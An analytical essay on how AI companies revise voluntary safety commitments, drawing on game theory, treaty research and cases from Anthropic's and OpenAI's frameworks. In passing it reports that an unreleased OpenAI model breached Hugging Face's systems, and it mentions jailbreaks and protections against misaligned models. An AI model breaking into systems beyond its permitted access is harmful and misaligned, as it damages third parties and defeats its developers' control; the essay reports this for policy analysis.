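# How voluntary AI safety commitments are revised as their deadlines approach

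## What AI companies have promised and what counts as changing a promise

A voluntary AI safety commitment is a public promise about safety practice that no law requires a company to make or keep. The newest large one is an accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (the owner of xAI) signed with the White House in September 2026. It listed steps but set no deadlines. On 3 December, the White House announced that the companies would hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027 (CNA, 2026).

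Companies that train the most capable AI models have made voluntary safety promises since 2023. The promises address severe dangers, such as a model that helps an amateur make a biological weapon or one that breaks into well-defended computer systems on its own. Companies have since changed the wording of many of these promises. It is often hard to tell from news coverage whether a company has broken its word by doing so, partly because "commitment" can mean several quite different things.

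### Kinds of commitment

Most of the detail in companies' promises is in their safety frameworks, which are published policies on which model capabilities require which safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, released its Preparedness Framework that December. Google DeepMind and Meta have since written their own. Companies can change these frameworks without an outsider's agreement. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated member of staff propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to guard the company's public mission.

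Pledges that many companies make to a government are broader and less detailed. In July 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic and others promised the Biden White House that they would test their models' security, share information and develop ways to detect AI-generated content. After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked 16 signatories for its article *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* whether they would keep these promises. Only some explicitly said they would, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. The 2026 accord is a similar pledge, and some of its steps repeat what the companies already did or had promised, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

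In a bilateral testing agreement, one company lets one government body examine its models. The US AI Safety Institute announced such agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order creating a looser arrangement, which PPC Land (2026) described as a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models before release. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each called the order an important step, and Anthropic said it looked forward to helping the White House carry it out. Such statements of support do not commit a company to submitting a particular model for review.

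Companies also set public goals with dates. Anthropic has kept a list of its goals, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, since February 2026. One was to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method of finding jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards) at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders in its bounty programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished in October, almost three months early. Anthropic's policy describes such goals as "not hard commitments", but according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company accepts that falling short would "reflect poorly" on it. The goals are worded more softly than the commitments in a framework, but their dates make failure much easier to spot.

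The main commitments so far, with the revisions that mattered most:

- July 2023: the White House publishes the first joint voluntary commitments.
- 19 September 2023: Anthropic issues version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy.
- December 2023: OpenAI issues its first Preparedness Framework, the date given in Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).
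- May 2024: companies from several countries make the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul.
- August 2024: Anthropic and OpenAI agree to testing by the US AI Safety Institute.
- 15 October 2024: Anthropic replaces its policy with version 2.0.
- 15 April 2025: OpenAI replaces its framework with version 2.
- 24 February 2026: Anthropic rewrites its policy as version 3.0, which introduces the roadmap of dated goals.
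- 2 June 2026: Trump's order offers companies voluntary review before release.
- 29 September 2026: six companies sign the White House accord.
- 30 November 2026: Anthropic announces that it has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures can keep up, as reported by Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.
- 3 December 2026: the White House announces dates for the accord.

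### Thresholds and dates

A promise can fall due on a set date or when a particular event occurs. "Hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026" has a calendar deadline, so on 1 January 2027 the company has either hired an auditor or missed the deadline.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a company's policy requires particular safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each danger it tracks. In cybersecurity, a model is rated High if, for example, it can automate an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended target, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model is rated Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help. OpenAI promises that if a model reaches this level, it will halt further development until it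 has specified adequate safeguards. This is a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or releasing models if the required safeguards are not ready.

The Critical threshold works as a deadline of unknown date, because the safeguards have to exist by the time a model reaches it, if one ever does. In April 2025 OpenAI had no Critical models and expected to update its Preparedness Framework again before it had one. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. Help Net Security reported that by August OpenAI could not rule out that its next model, Astra, was Critical. OpenAI was still rewriting the framework that month, and much of the existing version dated from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

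Under these frameworks, the company also decides whether a model has reached a threshold, and tests do not always give a clear answer. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached High and applied the safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic judged in February 2026 that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but it admitted on its page of policy updates that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). It is clear when a calendar deadline has arrived, but it may be unclear whether the company has delivered what it promised. For example, people could argue for a long time about what counts as a "minimum" standard due on 31 January.

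### Five things that look alike

An open revision is an announced change to the text, scope or date of a commitment. OpenAI provided a clear example in April 2025, when it announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* that it would handle the risk of AI persuasion outside the framework from then on, through usage rules and investigations of misuse.

Reinterpretation is harder to see because the wording stays the same. The safeguards that OpenAI's framework requires at High cybersecurity capability include protections, for large-scale internal use, against a misaligned model, meaning one that acts against its developers' intentions. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of violating California's AI safety law because it did not appear to have put these protections in place for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that the extra protections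 apply only when a model combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that its wording was "ambiguous" and pointed to the model's safety report, where it had explained what it meant.

The phrase OpenAI relies on appears in the framework's column describing the risk, but the column of required safeguards contains no such condition. The Midas Project's reading seems the more natural one, though OpenAI's is not absurd, since each safeguard is meant to address the risk listed beside it. The framework's text was the same before and after February. Fortune (2026) reported that outside experts discussed the same safeguard again in July 2026, after an unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

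A postponement changes the date of a promise but not what was promised. Anthropic had planned to finish the first phase of a study of extreme security practices by 15 May 2026. Ten days before that date, it moved the target to 30 September, saying it needed the staff for more urgent security work. This was also an open revision, because Anthropic announced the new date. If it had missed the original date without saying anything, that would have been a quiet breach, which is a failure to keep a promise while leaving its text unchanged.

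Outsiders mostly learn of quiet breaches when someone admits or leaks them, so the known cases are probably a poor sample. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted a few small ones. It had completed one round of model evaluations three days after the three-month deadline in its policy, and some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged the risk minimal and said the delay had produced better evaluations. After the missed deadline, it extended the interval to six months.

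Withdrawal means that the company no longer makes the promise. Anthropic's early policy sorted safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels, and the company promised to define the tests for each level by the time it built models at the level below. In March 2025 it dropped this promise, saying that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels, and promised instead to reconsider its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Anthropic made a far more significant withdrawal in February 2026, when it gave up its promise to hold models back, whatever its competitors did, until adequate safeguards were ready.

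### Looser, tighter or only clearer

A revision may loosen a commitment, tighten it or only clarify it, and the company's own label is weak evidence of which it does. A better test is to compare what the old and new versions require the company to do about the same model.

Anthropic's policy defines which threats its third level of security must withstand. Until 14 May 2025, it explicitly excluded only one kind of insider, highly sophisticated employees working under the control of a state. From that day it excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic called this a minor revision, and its reason may well be sound, but the change was still a loosening because the same model now needed less protection. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to the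 risk.

The test has the opposite result for version 3.2, of April 2026, which added to Anthropic's obligations. It gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports and to approve the choice of reviewers.

Clarifications are harder to classify. Anthropic had set one threshold at the point where AI compresses two years of progress into one. Readers noted that this could mean doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities or doubling the productivity of researchers, and in version 3.1 Anthropic chose the rate of progress. Anthropic points out that doubling productivity need not double progress, so a future model might meet the rejected definition without meeting the chosen one. For anyone who had understood the threshold to mean productivity, the clarification loosened the commitment. Anthropic said on its website that the update left the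 substance of the policy largely unchanged, while in the policy's changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to this threshold.

A single version can also weaken one requirement, tighten another and clarify a third. In July 2026, with version 3.4, Anthropic cut the guaranteed readership of its unredacted risk reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. It also committed to telling the public, at a high level, when it makes redactions. This tightened the text but changed little in practice, because its previous report had already done so. Anthropic also clarified that different outside reviewers may read different parts of a report. The test therefore applies to each requirement separately and doesn't give a single answer on whether version 3.4 was weaker.

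Comparing the old and new text works least well for the revisions that matter most. As of May 2026, Anthropic offered marked-up comparisons for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, all modest updates, but not for 2.0 or 3.0. A marked-up copy of a complete rewrite might not help much anyway. When a company replaces a list of specific controls with a duty to make a strong argument for safety, readers can only estimate how much of the original commitment remains.

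### Why revision is not in itself a fault

The companies presented these documents as open to change. Anthropic calls its policy "a living document", OpenAI wrote in its framework that it expected to update it, and Anthropic (2026) warns on its roadmap page that its goals are subject to change. What the companies know has also changed. Anthropic's first policy required tests with a sixfold safety margin between the models it had examined and the danger level. A year later, the company concluded that nobody could yet measure such a margin with confidence, and it settled for informal estimates. This loosened the requirement, but keeping the old rule would have meant promising a precision that did not exist. New knowledge can also lead to stricter rules. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI writes that the Hugging Face incident showed it should not rely on isolated test environments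 alone, and that it now trains its frontier models without live internet access. When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) also cited what it had learned in more than two years of using the policy.

Some revisions can still be harmful. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi thanks Anthropic for saying in advance that it would not keep its earlier promises, but argues that it still broke them because other people had relied on them. He seems right to treat the announcement and the reliance separately. A company that reserves the right to change its policy has given fair warning, but outsiders may have decided whether to trust it, or whether to press for a law, based on what the policy said at the time. Anthropic itself recognises that one kind of revision is worse than the rest, and says it will strive not to make its roadmap goals less ambitious simply because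 it cannot carry them out.

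## Why a promise worth making becomes worth changing

A company may be able to keep a promise and still gain by changing it, even if nobody has learned anything new since it signed. Economists call this time inconsistency, which means that a plan that was best when it was announced is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, analyzed the problem for governments, but it also explains much of how companies behave.

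### The benefits come first

Suppose a government wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain. If people were sure it would never build dams there, they would stay away. But once the houses exist, the government's best choice is to protect them. People expect this, so they build the houses and the government builds the dams. Patents raise a similar problem. A government promises inventors a temporary monopoly to encourage research, but once an invention exists, letting everyone copy it would be more efficient.

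Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if, in each period, it is the best choice given what people have already done and given that later policies will be chosen in the same way. The best overall plan also takes into account how expectations of later policy affect what people do now. A consistent policy matches that plan only if those expectations don't change earlier behaviour, or if that behaviour makes no difference to the outcome. A policymaker who decides afresh each period ignores the effect of expectations, because the earlier behaviour has already happened. This problem arises even though the policymaker in their model weighs the whole future, and even when everyone knows exactly what each policy does.

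A safety promise may help an AI company recruit researchers who worry about the technology, win customers' trust or persuade legislators that a law can wait. Many of these benefits come soon after the company signs, because people expect it to keep its word. The largest burdens tend to come later, when a finished model has to wait for its safeguards. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in September 2026 that "interventions like safety cases and monitoring have significant costs", according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. (A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.) Altman thought the interventions were well worth it, but a company that has already hired the researchers and avoided the law may come to disagree.

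Corporate emissions targets provide good evidence, from another field, for this order of benefits and drawbacks. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) covers 1,041 firms whose carbon emissions targets ended in 2020. After firms announced the targets, their media coverage became more positive and their scores from environmental rating agencies rose. Eighty-eight of the firms missed their targets, and the researchers found no significant drop in either measure afterwards, nor any significant reaction from the stock market. The media covered only three of these failures. Another 320 firms never disclosed their results.

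These results also differ from Kydland and Prescott's model, in which people foresee the change of policy. Rating agencies gave firms credit for announcing targets, which they should not have done if they expected firms to abandon any costly one. They may have expected firms to keep most of their targets, which would have been reasonable, since 61% did. Or they may have rewarded firms just for having a target, which is how Jiang and colleagues interpret the result. A company can profit from a promise it will later want to drop only if its audience is trusting in one of these ways. A legislator who has watched several companies withdraw their promises may not delay a law in return for another promise.

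### Two companies and one safeguard

Competition adds to the temptation. In an example with invented numbers, two AI companies have each promised to keep a safeguard, such as a month of testing before every release. Each earns 10 if both keep it, but only 6 if both drop it, because accidents and public anger hurt the whole industry. If only one drops it, that company releases its products first and earns 12, while the other earns 4.

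| What the company earns | Its rival keeps the safeguard | Its rival drops the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| It keeps the safeguard | 10 | 4 |
| It drops the safeguard | 12 | 6 |

Suppose first that the companies make this choice only once. If the rival keeps the safeguard, dropping it earns 12 instead of 10. If the rival drops it, dropping it too earns 6 instead of 4. Each company does better by dropping the safeguard whatever the other does, so both drop it and earn 6. Both could still have signed the promise sincerely, since each would earn 10 if both kept it.

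A penalty for dropping the safeguard can change this, whether it is a fine, lost customers or the resignation of valuable staff. Dropping is better by 2 in both columns, so a penalty of 2 makes the company indifferent and a larger one makes keeping the safeguard the better choice.

But companies release models repeatedly, so they may also keep a promise to protect future cooperation. Suppose that after one defection, neither company ever keeps the safeguard again. A company that defects earns 12 instead of 10 now, a gain of 2, but earns 6 instead of 10 in every later round, a loss of 4 each time. Whether defecting is worthwhile depends on d, the weight the company gives to the next round compared with the present one. If d = 0.9, for example, earning 10 in the next round counts as 9 now. The later losses add up to 4d/(1 − d), which is at least as large as the gain of 2 when d is at least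 1/3. The promise is then stable without any outside penalty.

Now suppose safety testing takes three months instead of one, so a company that skips it alone gets a longer lead and earns 16 instead of 12. For simplicity, the other numbers stay the same. The gain from defecting is now 6, while the loss in each later round is still 4, so the required weight rises to 0.6. A company with a weight of 0.5 would have kept the original promise but will break this one, even though it is no less honest or patient than before. The penalty needed to hold a company to its promise in a single round also rises, from 2 to 6, as long as its rival keeps testing. A penalty that was large enough when the companies signed may therefore be too small later.

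The weight d reflects both patience and the chance of another round with the same rival and similar stakes. A company has little future cooperation to protect if it expects one developer to win the race for advanced AI within two years, or if it is about to run out of money. If both companies know which round is the last, neither has a reason to keep the safeguard in that round. They then have no future cooperation to protect in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so cooperation fails from the start. *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining* (Harstad, 2020) applies this argument to climate treaties. A treaty that runs for a fixed term with no successor cannot enforce itself, which may be why the Paris Agreement asks countries for new pledges every five years.

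### Three other reasons to revise

Sometimes a company revises a promise because it has learned something about the risk or about the cost of the safeguard. Moore and Hart (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, start from the observation that people who write a contract often can't specify everything that might happen. They may not even be able to describe the possibilities well enough for a court to tell later which one occurred. The parties can partly make up for an incomplete contract by including a way to revise it. The sixfold safety margin that Anthropic found it could not measure looks like a case of this kind.

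One way to separate new information from time inconsistency is to ask what the company would have written at the start if it had known then what it knows now. If new information is the reason for the revision, it would have written the revised version, but if time inconsistency is the reason, it would have written the original again, because the original won over the researchers and legislators. The people who relied on the promise might also welcome a revision based on new information, whereas they would lose from the other kind. Outsiders often can't apply this test because the company knows much more than they do about its models and its costs. It can say that it has learned something new when it has merely found the promise burdensome.

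A company also has less reason to keep its promise if a rival never made the same promise. In the example, a company keeps the safeguard to protect future cooperation with its rival. If the rival drops the safeguard in every round regardless, there is no cooperation to protect. Keeping the safeguard then earns 4 a round and dropping it earns 6, so the company does better by dropping it, however much it cares about the future. It may still want a joint arrangement as much as it did when it signed. Anthropic made a similar argument in 2026, when it gave up its promise to hold models back whatever its competitors did. A conditional commitment, which binds a company only if its competitors do the same, would not need revising in this situation.

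Even if such a rival exists, the company might have dropped the safeguard anyway. In a single round, dropping it was better by 2 even when the other company kept it. Blaming a reckless competitor would be more convincing if the company said in advance that it would restore the promise once the competitor signed, but the competitor might never sign. Many of the proposals AI executives made in September 2026 for slowing development depended on cooperation between companies, and some on cooperation with China. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told AP that coordination between companies and governments on this scale was "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world.

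A shift in the political climate can also change companies' incentives, even if the risk, the safeguard and the competitors stay the same. Suppose the penalty of 2 in the example came from fear of a new law. If voters then elect a government that opposes such laws, the penalty disappears and companies again do better by dropping the safeguard. This may partly explain why only some companies reaffirmed their Biden-era promises after the 2024 election. Politics can also increase the pressure on companies. By announcing dates for its accord in December 2026, the White House probably made it more embarrassing for the six companies to do nothing.

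### Why a good record may mean little

Companies and governments keep many of their promises, even though they often have reasons to break them. In the early 1990s, several scholars of international relations found that states generally complied with treaties even with little enforcement. They attributed most lapses to vague wording, limited capacity, and economic or social changes beyond governments' control. They concluded that managing treaties better would do more good than threatening punishment.

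Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accepted the finding but rejected the conclusion. States choose which treaties to sign, and they mostly choose ones that require little more than they would have done anyway. Downs and colleagues compare this to a school district that cuts its orchestras' rehearsals. A school board member counts the mistakes at concerts and finds no more than in a district that made no cuts. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras may have switched to easier music.

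Downs and colleagues judge how difficult a treaty is by its "depth", meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their model of two countries that both start with tariffs of 100%, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty as the agreed tariff cut gets larger. The threat of two periods of punishment is enough to deter cheating on a cut of 5%. Even the threat of permanent punishment can support a cut of only about 37%, although the countries care a lot about the future, with a weight of 0.95 on the next period. The temptation grows for the same reason as in the example of the two AI companies, where it rose from 12 to 16.

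The historical evidence mostly supports this argument. Countries made most of their cuts in emissions of chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer, before they ratified the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that required the cuts. In the Uruguay Round of trade talks, governments agreed on deeper commitments and also gave the new World Trade Organization stronger powers to authorise punishment. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was unusually ambitious for an arms treaty, and its members often broke it. It allowed navies to convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but two American conversions came closer to 36,000.

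Some treaties from the end of the Cold War are harder to explain. The strategic arms treaty START cut the nuclear warheads it covered by about 40% and had no provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues admit that there is no easy answer, but suggest that the treaty was less deep than it looks because the Soviet political system that had built the weapons no longer existed. This is plausible, but it also shows a weakness in the argument. Nobody can observe what states would have done without a treaty, so a defender of the theory can always guess that they would have disarmed anyway.

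The same difficulty will affect any assessment of the White House accord. If all six companies hire auditors by 31 December 2026, they will have kept that part of their promise. But this will be weak evidence that voluntary promises work if they would have hired auditors anyway. A better test would be a step that at least one of the companies had clearly been unwilling to take. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, seems to have had something like depth in mind in September when he ranked possible agreements between governments. He thought the most feasible was a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as producing biological weapons, followed by testing models before release, a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and finally a substantial slowdown or pause.

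### When each party writes its own promise

How parties negotiate also affects how much they promise. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, governments bargained over one another's emissions cuts, so each country's concessions depended on those of others. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country announces its own cuts and the parties review them every five years, a procedure known as pledge-and-review. AI companies do something similar when each writes its own safety framework.

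In Harstad's model, every country benefits from the others' cuts and pays for its own, at a cost that rises with the square of the cut. With n countries taking part, each one pledges

x = w(n − 1)α/β

where x is the cut beyond what the country would have made without a treaty, α is the value to it of one unit of another country's cut, and β measures how steeply its own costs rise. The pledge x therefore corresponds closely to depth in the sense used by Downs and colleagues. The remaining term, w, is the weight that each pledge gives to the interests of the other countries. Harstad sets it at 1 for bargaining of the Kyoto kind and argues that under pledge-and-review it normally lies between 0 and 1/2. So if the same countries take part in both, pledge-and-review at least halves what they promise.

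The weight is above zero because the other parties can object. *A Theory of Pledge-and-Review Bargaining* (Harstad, 2022) models a process in which each party proposes only its own contribution, and all parties must then approve the whole set. A party that doesn't know how small a pledge the others will tolerate offers somewhat more than it otherwise would, to avoid the delay a rejection would cause. Without this uncertainty, every party would promise only what it was going to do anyway, according to slides Harstad (2021) prepared on the model.

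Pledge-and-review has two advantages that partly make up for the shallow pledges. First, more parties are willing to join because they have to do less. In the model, about 1 + 2/w parties join. When w is 1, that is only 3 parties, but when w is 1/97, it is 195, roughly the membership of the Paris Agreement. With that many more members, total cuts can be larger. Second, parties are more likely to keep shallow pledges without enforcement, because they gain less by breaking them.

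The first advantage is limited for frontier AI, where only a few companies matter. If there were six, the formula implies that all of them would already join at a weight of 0.4, and a lower weight would only make their promises shallower. Pledges stay above zero in Harstad's model because each party needs the others' approval, but no AI company needs its rivals' approval for its safety framework. His model therefore suggests that these frameworks would require little beyond what each company would have done anyway.

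Pause commitments don't fit this prediction well, because halting work on a valuable model is a large departure from ordinary business. Time inconsistency may explain why companies made such promises anyway. When OpenAI made its promise in April 2025, none of its models was close to being halted, so the company gave up little by making it. The company may also have thought that halting would be the right thing to do.

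### What the theory leaves open

Time inconsistency and the two-company example explain why companies come under pressure to revise their promises, but not whether they will weaken or strengthen them. If a safeguard becomes cheaper, or an accident makes the public less forgiving, a company making the same calculation can have reason to keep its promise or even strengthen it. The two-company example is therefore consistent with OpenAI tightening its rules on test environments after its model breached Hugging Face.

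The theory is also poor at predicting when a revision will happen. If the numbers in the example stay the same, a company either drops the safeguard in the first round or never drops it. To predict a revision at a particular time, one has to add an assumption, such as a rise in costs or a last round that both companies can see coming. The pressure is probably greatest just before a deadline, when the missing safeguard is holding up a product, but this is an assumption about costs that doesn't follow from the theory.

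The most serious omission is that the companies in the example care only about what they earn. Some of the people who run AI companies believe that the technology could be catastrophic, some of their staff would resign over a broken promise, and a reputation for honesty may be valuable in other dealings. The example can easily include these motives. If a company's managers value the safeguard at 3 for its own sake, keeping it when the rival does too is worth 13 to them, more than the 12 they would get by dropping it. But if we can choose this number after seeing what the company did, the theory can explain any behaviour. It is informative only if we can estimate the strength of these motives beforehand, for example from what the company has already given up for safety.

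The climate targets show that the omission matters. Although failure had no visible consequences for most firms, 61% of firms met their targets. Downs and colleagues would suspect that the targets were easy. Jiang and colleagues found some evidence against this, since more ambitious targets were no more likely to fail, but a target can look ambitious and still match what a firm had already planned. They also found that firms whose emissions received more media attention met their targets more often. Attention may work as a penalty, but firms in the public eye may also differ from others in many ways.

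OpenAI presents a similar puzzle. It said in September 2026 that it would not sell shares to the public that year while it continued its safety efforts. A company that cared only about its earnings in the current round would be very unlikely to do this. Its leaders may have believed the danger was real, or feared the reaction to another incident after the Hugging Face one. If they acted mostly out of fear, their restraint should weaken once the public loses interest, but it should last longer if they acted out of conviction.

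## The clauses that permit revision and the forms revision takes

Companies often foresee that they may want to do less than they have promised, so they include an escape clause, a provision that lets them do less in stated circumstances. Research on treaties suggests that such a clause can make a promise last longer, provided that the promiser has to give something up to use it.

### What an exit should cost

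*The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) studies governments that agree to keep tariffs low without knowing how hard their own industries will later press for protection. A government can usually resist this pressure, but occasionally the pressure is so strong that the government would rather break the agreement, which may then collapse. An escape clause lets the government raise a tariff temporarily, accept a penalty and then return to the agreement. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which governed much of world trade after the Second World War, had such a clause. Exporting countries could demand compensation from a government that used it and retaliate if they got none.

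The example of the two AI companies shows how large the cost should be. A company that gives the next round a weight of 0.5 loses future cooperation worth 4 if it breaks its promise, so it will break the promise for a gain of 6 but not for a gain of 2. Suppose the larger gain arises only in a rare bad round, when testing takes unusually long.

A clause could let the company skip testing for one round at a penalty of c, after which both companies carry on as before. In an ordinary round, the company uses the clause only if c is less than 2. In the bad round, breaking the promise leaves it ahead by 6 − 4 = 2, while using the clause leaves it ahead by 6 − c, so it prefers the clause if c is less than 4. (This ignores the small effect that later bad rounds have on the value of cooperation.) A penalty between 2 and 4 therefore keeps the company testing in ordinary rounds and preserves the agreement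 in bad ones. If the penalty is below 2, the company skips testing every round and the promise has no effect. If it is above 4, the company breaks the promise in the bad round, as it would without the clause.

An AI company faces no financial penalty for relaxing its own safety framework. Any deterrent has to come from conditions in the framework's text, such as a duty to announce the change, and from the reactions of staff, customers and legislators.

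Planned renegotiation is another way to build in flexibility. *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos, 2001) describes how states that don't know how an agreement will divide its benefits among them can limit its duration, learn from experience and then negotiate again. During the negotiation of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s, some states without nuclear weapons, including West Germany and Italy, did not want to bind themselves forever. The treaty therefore had an initial term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

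This worked partly because the members had to decide together and at a set time. An AI company can rewrite its framework alone whenever it likes. OpenAI promises to review its Preparedness Framework at least once a year, but it does not promise to leave the text unchanged between reviews. A promise does little to restrain a company that can revise it just as a safeguard becomes expensive.

Koremenos also found that planned renegotiation is worth less when outcomes vary for reasons unrelated to the agreement, because the parties then learn little about how well it works. This is a serious problem for promises about rare disasters. A year without a catastrophe is weak evidence about whether the safeguards were necessary, but a company quickly finds out what they cost. It will therefore tend to favour looser terms unless it also learns about the danger from tests or near misses.

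### OpenAI's revision of April 2025

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower the safeguards it requires against a danger if another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support this.

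The argument for the clause is that a second dangerous model adds little risk if anyone can already use the first. This is reasonable when the people OpenAI is worried about can use the rival's model, but much less convincing when the rival hasn't released its model or sells it only to customers it has checked.

The main deterrent to using the clause is that OpenAI would have to announce publicly that it was lowering its protection against, say, biological weapons, which would probably be embarrassing. OpenAI must also remain more protective than the rival, which limits how much it could gain by using the clause. But it could meet this condition by being slightly more protective than the least careful developer, and OpenAI itself judges whether the conditions hold.

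OpenAI may also be able to reach the same result without meeting the escape clause's conditions, which do not apply when its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of its own leaders, decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. In making that decision, the group considers, among other factors, the "baseline risk from other deployments", including rivals' models. OpenAI might answer that any real lowering of its requirements would have to go through the clause, but the text does not clearly separate such a change from the group's ordinary judgement.

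The clause drew the harshest criticism. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, told Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said that competitive pressure rather than safety governed the company's decisions. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* is otherwise severe about OpenAI but more favourable to the clause. The analyst did not trust OpenAI to stay more protective than its rivals, but thought a promise to say so publicly and provide evidence was better than none. The clause might also make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards were inadequate.

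If a commitment is too hard to exit, a company may prefer to breach it quietly, especially when outsiders are unlikely to notice. An easy exit that a company uses openly could therefore leave the public better informed than a strict promise that it breaks secretly.

Some reports overstated another part of the revision. Under both the old and new versions, OpenAI could release a highly capable model if its safeguards were good enough. Goldman and Kahn wrote that OpenAI had previously refused to release any model above "medium" risk and would now consider releasing "high risk" models with appropriate precautions, but the old limits applied to a model's score after OpenAI had added safeguards. Two months before the revision, OpenAI (2025) described the parallel rule for development in the same way, saying that work could continue only on models that scored "high" or below after mitigation.

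Version 2 changed how OpenAI would show that its safeguards work. Previously, OpenAI repeated its tests of dangerous capabilities on the model with safeguards in place. AI Lab Watch called this inadequate, because safeguards that work when a user simply asks a dangerous question may fail against a jailbreak. OpenAI now assesses each safeguard and how well it works. This method is better, but the standard is less definite, since the safeguards need only "sufficiently minimize" the risk and OpenAI doesn't specify how confident it must be that they do.

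### The removal of persuasion

Version 2 also removed persuasion from its tracked categories, so OpenAI would no longer test models before release for their ability to manipulate people on a large scale. OpenAI now tracks a capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI decided that persuasion did not meet these criteria.

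Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called this a mistake, given how persuasive language models were becoming. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at Brookings, said persuasion could be especially dangerous to children and to people in authoritarian states. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi found OpenAI's argument "entirely unpersuasive" and pointed to the framework's earlier definition of Critical persuasion. That definition described a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their interests, and such a model could surely cause severe harm.

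A safety researcher outside OpenAI, who spoke anonymously, defended the removal to Goldman and Kahn. He said manipulation is hard to evaluate before release and is a vaguer danger than help with a weapon or a cyberattack, and he thought it reasonable to handle it through terms of service. AI Lab Watch also thought the removal was right. The difficulty of measuring manipulation seems a fair reason to doubt the old tests, but a weaker reason to stop tracking the danger altogether. OpenAI could have moved persuasion to its new "research categories", which it had created for dangers that it could not yet measure well or that had not met its criteria.

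### Promises OpenAI had not been keeping

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, said he was "overall happy" to see the new version, which he said had probably taken a lot of work and wasn't strictly required. But he accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", because it no longer required tests of fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning is extra training that adapts a model to a task, and a malicious user could use it to bring out dangerous abilities. Version 2 mentions testing fine-tuned models mainly for cases where OpenAI plans to release a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) so that anybody can modify it.

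According to AI Lab Watch, OpenAI had ignored both the old requirement and a promise that qualified independent parties would audit its test results. Under version 2, outsiders evaluate a model only if OpenAI decides that the release warrants it, which the analyst called "weaker but more honest" than the old text. If this account is right, the revision loosened the text without changing what OpenAI did, so conduct that had quietly breached the old version complied with the new one. In its own list of changes, OpenAI doesn't report what happened to either promise, although it does say that it was giving less priority to safety drills.

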